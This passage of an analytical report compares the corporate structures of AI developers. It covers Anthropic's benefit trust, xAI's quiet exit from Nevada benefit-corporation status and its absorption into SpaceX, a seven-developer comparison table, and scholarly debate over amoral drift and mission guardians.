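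Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance and not one for AI safety. The careers of the four trustees in office at the time of the October filing support his view. They came from global health, economics, national security and physics, and none was known for work on AI safety, which Anthropic lists first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. They could still hire advisers or elect a director with that expertise.

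Their expertise would matter most in a dispute over a dangerous model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, wrote that the filing identifies who can pause a release, and urged investors to ask whether that authority would hold if Anthropic missed a revenue target. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on such a decision. The trustees have no authority over daily management, so they would have to act through their directors, who could order a delay only if they learned of the danger before the release. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation's safety committee has explicit authority to halt a release itself.

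## xAI's adoption and loss of benefit status, 2023 to 2026

Elon Musk founded xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in March 2023, and it became a Nevada benefit corporation the next month. It had dropped that status by May 9, 2024, but did not announce the change, which became widely known only in August 2025. xAI had no known counterpart to the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust, so its public mission depended on a charter that its shareholders could amend.

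### The charter

Musk registered X.AI Corp. in Nevada on March 9, 2023. He was the only director, and his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, was the secretary, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The company began as an ordinary for-profit corporation. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's online business registry, shows only for-profit articles of incorporation as of April 14. xAI amended them in April to become a benefit corporation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of the nonprofit's safety ratings of AI companies. The amendment must therefore have come in the second half of that month.

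xAI's general purpose was now to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", a line from its filing quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups*. The words come almost directly from Nevada's definition of a general public benefit, which every benefit corporation in the state must pursue anyway. They mention neither AI nor safety.

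A Nevada benefit corporation's charter can add a specific public benefit, but the published accounts of xAI's charter don't mention one. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly. An xAI director who wanted to delay a risky model would have had to justify the delay by the interests of society in general.

### What Nevada law required

The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026) contains the state's rules for benefit corporations, which date from 2013. Directors must consider how their decisions affect seven things:

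- shareholders
- the workforce, including suppliers' workers
- customers, as beneficiaries of the public benefit
- the community and society
- the local and global environment
- the company's own short-term and long-term interests
- its ability to achieve its public benefit.

Directors don't have to put any of these first unless the company has said it will prioritize a specific benefit named in its charter. Delaware's balancing duty also sets no order of priority.

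The two states differ more on who can sue and how a company can leave.

| Question | Nevada benefit corporation | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| What benefit must it pursue? | A general benefit to society and the environment; a specific one is optional | At least one specific benefit, named in the charter |
| What must directors do? | Consider seven factors | Balance three sets of interests |
| Who can sue over the benefit? | The company, any director, a holder of 2% of one class of shares, owners of 5% of a parent company, or anyone the charter or bylaws authorize | Holders of 2% of all shares, or of $2 million in stock if a large company is listed |
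| What vote ends the status? | Two-thirds of every class of shares | A majority of the outstanding stock |

Nevada's 2% test can be much easier to meet. If a company has 1 billion common shares and 50 million preferred shares, an investor with 1 million preferred shares owns 2% of that class and can sue in Nevada, despite owning only about 0.1% of the company. Nevada also lets a company give outsiders the right to sue, so xAI could have named a safety charity in its charter, but nothing public indicates that it did.

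A plaintiff who wins such a case cannot collect damages from the company or its directors for failing to create the promised benefit, though a court can make the losing side pay the plaintiff's legal costs if the failure had no justification. As in Delaware, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company is meant to benefit them. Nevada requires the company to report on the benefit every year, rather than every two years as in Delaware, and to post the report on its website.

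### The procedure for leaving

A Nevada benefit corporation leaves by deleting one statement from its charter, the sentence that identifies it as a benefit corporation. The shareholders must approve the deletion by what the statute calls the "minimum status vote", which has two parts:

1. Every class and series of shares can vote, even those that normally have no vote under the charter.
2. Within each class or series, holders of at least two-thirds of all the votes must approve. As in Delaware, not voting counts as a no.

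The ordinary Nevada rules for amending a charter also apply. The company then files the amendment with the secretary of state, and anyone can look it up. The benefit statute doesn't require a press release, a notice to customers or a statement of reasons. No official reviews whether the change is good for the public, although the attorneys general did so for OpenAI's restructuring.

Under the statute, a shareholder who opposes a company's decision to become a benefit corporation can make the company buy their shares at market value, but the statute gives no such right to a shareholder who opposes a decision to give up that status.

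If xAI followed this procedure, holders of at least two-thirds of each class of its stock agreed to end its benefit status. Some investors may therefore have known about the change long before the public did.

### How the change became known

xAI was a benefit corporation for about a year. CNBC found in Nevada's records that the company no longer had that status by May 9, 2024, and reported the change in August 2025. TipRanks' *Elon Musk’s xAI Secretly Changed Its Public Benefit Corporation Status* repeated CNBC's finding.

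xAI joined Musk's federal suit against OpenAI in November 2024, six months after giving up its benefit status. From then on, its lawyers described it in the suit as a Nevada benefit corporation, according to the Future of Life Institute. In the *Second Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2025) of May 22, 2025, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff again described xAI as "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk to help accelerate scientific research via AI".

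CNBC thought Toberoff seemed unaware of the change, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. According to a footnote in the complaint, the lawyers, under a court order, had changed little from the previous version apart from three claims. This may be why the description survived into 2025, but it doesn't explain why the lawyers used it in November 2024, when it was already wrong.

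OpenAI's lawyers made the same mistake in their April 2025 counterclaims, calling xAI a Nevada public benefit corporation, even though they had reason to look for weaknesses in Musk's case. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Company Structure Mandate* (2025) still listed xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a legal commentary, discussed the risks and rewards of xAI's benefit status after xAI had given it up. The amendment ending that status was a public record.

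### Why xAI may have dropped the status

xAI gave no public reason. Musk discussed his companies' legal forms at the OpenAI trial in April 2026, where he testified that xAI was a for-profit business. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue artificial general intelligence, he answered that he had created OpenAI and asked, "Why would I create another one?" (Local News Matters). This doesn't explain the exit, because a benefit corporation is also a for-profit business.

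#### Raising money

The timing fits this explanation. On May 26, 2024, less than three weeks after the date in the records, xAI announced it had raised $6 billion. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that the rising cost of AI pushes companies toward financial goals whatever their legal form, and xAI had the same costs as its rivals.

Benefit status doesn't limit investors' returns. While it was a benefit corporation, xAI disclosed plans to raise at least $1 billion, The Decoder reported. Anthropic and OpenAI later raised more than $100 billion each as Delaware public benefit corporations. There is no public evidence that an investor asked xAI to drop the status.

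Nevada's voting rule gives a more specific reason to drop benefit status before a large investment. Investors who receive a new class or series of shares vote separately on any later exit from that status, and holders of just over a third of that class can block it. If Musk already wanted to leave, it would have been easier to do so before new investors arrived. The rule explains the timing of the exit better than Musk's motive for it.

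#### Avoiding duties

xAI did not deliver the annual reports on its social and environmental impact, according to MediaPost's summary of CNBC's findings. The statute sets a deadline of 120 days after the end of the fiscal year. If xAI used the calendar year, its first report was due on April 29, 2024, ten days before the date by which the status was gone.

A month after xAI gave up its benefit status, it began running dozens of natural gas turbines at its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. By August 2025, xAI and its supplier had not installed the pollution controls they had promised, and the NAACP was suing xAI over alleged violations of the Clean Air Act.

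The turbines are limited evidence of why xAI gave up its benefit status. As a benefit corporation, xAI would have had to consider the local environment, but its directors could have done so and still installed the turbines. The Clean Air Act applies to xAI whatever its legal form. Giving up the status mainly freed xAI from publishing an annual assessment of its own environmental record, which would have been awkward with the turbines running. That is a plausible motive, but only the dates support it.

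#### Planned mergers

xAI acquired Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. Nevada requires the same two-thirds vote of every class for a merger that would end a company's benefit status. It also requires that vote from an ordinary corporation that merges into a benefit corporation. Leaving early could therefore have made some kinds of merger simpler.

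This is the weakest of the explanations. The first merger came more than ten months after xAI dropped its benefit status, and no public record shows that Musk was planning either merger in May 2024. A merger also does not have to end benefit status, because a benefit corporation can continue as another company's subsidiary.

#### Musk's control

Musk's control of xAI helps explain how the company could give up its benefit status so quietly, but not why it did so. He was its only director at the start. SpaceX later described both mergers as deals between companies "under common control", which is good evidence that he controlled xAI by March 2025.

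Even so, a majority of the total vote would not have been enough. If Musk had held 90% of the common shares and 20% of a preferred series, he could have carried the common vote alone but would still have needed holders of about another 47% of the preferred series to agree. xAI's ownership in May 2024 is not public, so it is unclear whether Musk could meet the test without other investors' votes.

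Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI makes xAI's decision to drop benefit status harder to explain. He was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public mission, and benefit status helped present xAI as a more responsible competitor. Dropping it gave OpenAI an obvious reply, even if OpenAI's lawyers missed it at first. The explanations that best fit the dates are that xAI wanted to avoid the reports and that it wanted to drop the status before new investors gained a vote, but neither is established.

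### From X to SpaceX

xAI's acquisition of X Holdings, the owner of the social network, took effect on March 28, 2025. Both businesses then belonged to X.AI Holdings Corp. SpaceX acquired that company on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Musk said he wanted to combine AI, rockets and space-based internet in one company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026). xAI also needed money. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that xAI had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, and that much of that revenue came from Musk's other businesses.

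In May 2026 Musk said that xAI would no longer exist as a separate company. SpaceX listed its shares in June, raising $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克AI公司更名，正式变为SpaceXAI* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that the AI business officially took the name SpaceXAI in July.

SpaceX is a for-profit Texas corporation with two classes of common stock. Class A shares, which are sold to the public, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the directors. In its June filing, SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, mostly through Class B stock. He can therefore elect the whole board. Like Anthropic, SpaceX is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules.

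### What could have kept the status in place

On paper, Nevada protects benefit status better than Delaware does. If SpaceX were a Delaware PBC with the same shares, Musk's 82.4% of the vote would exceed the majority needed to end the status. Under Nevada's rule, he would also need two-thirds of the Class A votes, so public shareholders with more than a third of that class could stop him.

That protection works only if the people who can block the change want to. xAI's early investors had bought shares in a business led by Musk and had little financial reason to defend a duty to consider society and the environment. The two-thirds rule let each class of investors protect itself but gave the public no way to do so.

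xAI could have used the same rule to create a much stronger protection. It could have issued a single share, in a class of its own, to a charity or a panel of trustees. Because every class votes separately on leaving, even if it has no other votes, that one shareholder could have vetoed the exit. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave special stock to a body with a stated duty to the mission, though mainly to elect directors. If xAI had such a shareholder, it did not stop the change.

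Ordinary benefit status would have been even less secure after the SpaceX merger. SpaceX, which Musk controls, owned every share of xAI, so it could have supplied the required two-thirds vote of every class and ended the status without asking any outside investor.

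## The forms chosen by other developers, and how similar they are

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both played leading parts in Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 and later left OpenAI to start AI companies. According to Gioino, neither of their companies has a body like the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust that can overrule investors for the sake of a mission.

### Companies founded by former OpenAI leaders

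Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and by July it had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab* describes it as a public benefit corporation, which does not by itself show who controls it. The Information reported that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times as many votes as standard shares, according to Fortune's *The new extreme in founder-friendly deals* (2025). The company declined to comment.

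If all the shares vote together and the founding team owns a fraction f of them, the team has a majority when:

100f > 1 − f, so f > 1/101

The founders could therefore outvote everyone else while owning about 1% of the company.

Murati also reportedly has extra votes on the board. The venture capitalist Nnamdi Okike told Fortune that such an arrangement was rare and "invalidates the core function of the board", because the other directors no longer matter if one founder can win every vote. The other directors could not outvote Murati if she neglected the company's public benefit.

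Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, plans to build only one product, a safe AI system far more capable than people. It says on its website that its team, investors and business model are all aligned with that goal. Having no other products spares the company some commercial pressure, but its investors can change their minds, and the website statement does not bind its directors. Gleanmark's *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, an entry in a trademark directory, lists the company as a corporation, which could mean either an ordinary corporation or a PBC.

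### Laboratories inside larger companies

DeepMind was a British company when Google bought it in 2014, and its founders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those that nonprofit groups use. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended the talks in 2021. Google DeepMind still belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, which is an ordinary corporation. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control it through shares with ten votes each. Meta, which has its own AI laboratories, is also an ordinary corporation, and Mark Zuckerberg controls it in the same way. xAI has been in a similar position since February 2026, when it became part of Musk's SpaceX.

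### Seven developers compared

| Developer | Form at founding | Form in December 2026 | Who elects most directors | Limit on investors' returns | What can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware nonprofit corporation | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation | None since October 2025 | The Foundation's board gives up its controlling stock |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | Listed Delaware PBC | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Founders and employees together, on one reading of its filing |
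| xAI | Nevada for-profit corporation, soon a benefit corporation | Part of SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation | Musk | None | Musk loses his majority of the votes |
| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC | PBC | Probably the founders, going by press reports | None known | Not public |
| Safe Superintelligence | Corporation; benefit status unclear | Corporation; benefit status unclear | Not public | None known | Not public |
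| Google DeepMind | British private company | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Page and Brin | None | Page and Brin lose their majority of the votes |
| Meta's laboratories | Part of an ordinary listed corporation | Part of an ordinary listed corporation | Zuckerberg | None | Zuckerberg loses his majority of the votes |

Comparisons of developers' legal forms can easily confuse ownership with control. OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the shares when the recapitalization closed, and it still appoints every director. Fortune (2026) described this division of shares as the nonprofit ceding "74% control".

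### Three tests of convergence

Whether these developers have converged depends on what they are supposed to have in common. Three tests separate the possibilities:

- **Legal label:** the company is a benefit corporation in law.
- **Control:** the same kind of person or body elects most of the directors.
- **Economic rights:** investors own shares with no fixed limit on their returns.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence mainly build AI. The other three developers belong to large listed companies with other businesses.

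| Test | Four specialized AI companies | All seven developers |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit corporation | 3, or 4 if Safe Superintelligence is one | 3 or 4 |
| A body devoted to the mission elects most directors | 2 | 2 |
| Founders elect most directors | 1, going by press reports | 4 |
| No fixed limit on returns | 2 confirmed, 2 likely | 5 confirmed, 2 likely |

At least three-quarters of the specialized companies have the benefit-corporation label, but only about half of all seven developers do, so it looks like the industry's standard only if the listed companies are left out. Including them changes the picture of control even more. Among the specialized companies, the most common known holder of control is a mission body, but across all seven developers, founders control twice as many boards as mission bodies do.

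Nearly every developer meets the economic test because its investors hold ordinary shares, but so do investors in most other industries. OpenAI was the exception until it stopped capping its investors' returns.

In these counts, a startup with no product on sale has the same weight as Google. Companies in the same group also differ. For example, OpenAI's Foundation appoints the company's whole board, while Anthropic's trust appoints only four of seven directors.

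### How profit incentives may wear down a mission

Some scholars expect profit to take priority over a company's other goals, whichever structure the company picks. In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one way this happens and called it amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains their theory and adapts it to AI companies.

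Hart and Zingales had in mind a listed company with many small shareholders. Suppose a bidder offers to buy it at $10 a share above the market price, planning to raise profits by polluting. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She might gladly give up $50,000 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone. But if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that her shares decide the outcome, refusing is worth just five cents to her:

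$50,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $0.05

She sells, and so do other shareholders who reason the same way, even if they would all prefer a clean company. Directors who expect this may start polluting first, so that no bidder can offer shareholders more than they can.

Hart and Zingales propose remedies that take power from ordinary shareholders, such as stock with extra votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted versions of these remedies. The Harvard chapter argues that both companies weakened the wrong group, and that the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without.

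The argument starts with startups paying employees partly in equity, because they have little cash and banks rarely lend to them. An employee who earns only a salary has reason to prefer a stable company, since she could lose her job if a gamble fails and might earn nothing extra if it succeeds. Equity gives her a share of the gains, so risky but potentially profitable choices become more attractive. AI companies depend on scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing, so the people with these incentives can also cripple the company by leaving.

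The chapter's main evidence is Altman's dismissal, after which outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing their own stakes at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman's return, and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft had similar leverage. Altman had said earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would effectively be paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

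Changes in OpenAI's stated mission also fit the theory. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety. But Jesse Fried, the Harvard scholar who studied Anthropic's override, told Gioino that dropping the word "safely" mattered little because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. A change of wording is weaker evidence of drift than a change in what the company does.

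The best reply to the superstakeholder argument is that it underrates ordinary investors, whose threat to these companies the chapter calls "virtually nonexistent". The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 on terms that would turn their money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a for-profit business without profit caps. These new investors helped end the limits on returns, even though employees may have decided who ran OpenAI in 2023.

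The directors' mistakes and employees' fear of a collapse could also explain much of what happened in 2023. The chapter acknowledges that its account is partly speculation.

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) examines structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's and identifies several sources of pressure. As Fried and Reiter summarize Weiss's argument, venture investors can use the next installment of funding as leverage, large technology partners can put their own interests ahead of safety, and an indispensable founder can block a focus on safety. This broader account fits OpenAI's history better than one that singles out employees and suppliers.

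The Harvard chapter proposes changing how companies pay employees. Companies could award them more shares for meeting safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. But someone would have to measure safety fairly, and such awards usually depend on about three years of results, while some dangers might take decades to appear. Companies could also pay cash instead of equity and raise the money with unusual bonds. One type would not have to be repaid if the company achieved its social goals. Another would turn into equity if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting the existing owners. Few investors would buy such bonds at the scale AI companies need.

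The chapter's argument also gives reason to worry about the Class E votes that employees gained through Anthropic's 2026 listing. These votes give some superstakeholders formal power in addition to their ability to threaten to leave.

### When a mission's guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that profit may wear down a mission, but they warn of a different failure. They use the term "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors to protect a mission. Companies that appoint guardians believe that:

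- the business should benefit society as well as its investors
- directors chosen by investors will not make it do so
- guardians who answer to nobody else can represent society.

Fried and Reiter dispute the last belief. They argue that a company can measure profit and pay managers to increase it, but cannot measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward guardians for it. If investors cannot remove the guardians either, little prevents the guardians from making a serious mistake, which may harm investors and bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

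Fried and Reiter think this has happened twice, first in the Ben & Jerry's dispute over sales in Israel and then in Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. They add that several safety-minded researchers later left OpenAI for new companies that could compete with it.

The Harvard chapter cites research that found companies controlled by foundations relatively profitable and suggested that they can protect a long-term purpose, especially when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. But Fried and Reiter argue that little can be learned about OpenAI from the best-known examples. The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income to support a school, so it needs the company to make money. The foundation that controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk likewise depends on the company's profits to fund research. OpenAI's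 Foundation also benefits from profit, but its mission could require it to stop a profitable product.

The strongest challenge to their argument is a different reading of Ben & Jerry's. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that the structure left a socially minded subsidiary exposed to a parent company with different motives. Unilever had kept control of finances and operations, which let it get around the directors. On this view, the directors failed because they had too little power. That explains how Unilever defeated them, but it doesn't explain why they started a fight they were likely to lose.

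The OpenAI case is weaker evidence than Fried and Reiter suggest. Its investors faced a serious risk, but the company's valuation had nearly tripled by the following February. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been safer if the directors had left Altman in place. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had also lasted about two decades before its public collapse. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes he and Reiter discuss.

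Fried and Reiter saw a second check on Anthropic's guardians besides the stockholders' override. Some board decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director chosen by investors. The trust's four directors were only 57% of a board of seven, so they could not make those decisions alone. But the rule no longer appeared in the charter that loops examined in October 2026, and the listing has since weakened investors' hold over the trust as well. Fried and Reiter's comparison, from May, therefore overstates investors' current power over Anthropic's guardians.

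Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence fit that prediction but only weakly support it, because both have founders who went through the same crisis at OpenAI. Founders who can keep control themselves also have little reason to give it to trustees, whether or not they know about the Ben & Jerry's case.

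Fried told Gioino that OpenAI never really chose its current arrangement. It started as a nonprofit, and each later change had to work around that. Anthropic could have picked any structure and deliberately chose its trust. Their similar results on the control test therefore do not mean that both companies independently decided guardians were the best solution.

### The limits of corporate governance

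Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) draws five lessons and a warning from the turmoil at OpenAI. He argued that even inventive structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive while companies needed so much investment.

Tallarita warned about the scale of the harm AI could cause. According to Board Agenda's summary, he argued that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. Governments do not rely on ordinary company rules to control nuclear weapons or dangerous biological agents, and Tallarita thinks AI needs similarly exceptional controls. He wrote that company structures could help during a transition but could not be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

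The events of 2023 support his claim that a board's legal authority can fail in practice, but they don't show that governments would do better. Fried and Reiter note that governments have limited ability to regulate such fast-changing technology, which is one reason to want guardians inside companies. However, they doubt that guardians at one or two companies would help society much, because competitors could take up any profitable project those companies abandoned for safety reasons.

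A more promising answer to Tallarita is that public officials can work through a company's legal form. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured OpenAI's safety rule in 2025 without a new AI law. Tallarita has pointed out that such officials are usually too busy and short of staff to police charities well. This route also seems unavailable at the other six developers, since none is known to be controlled by a charity.
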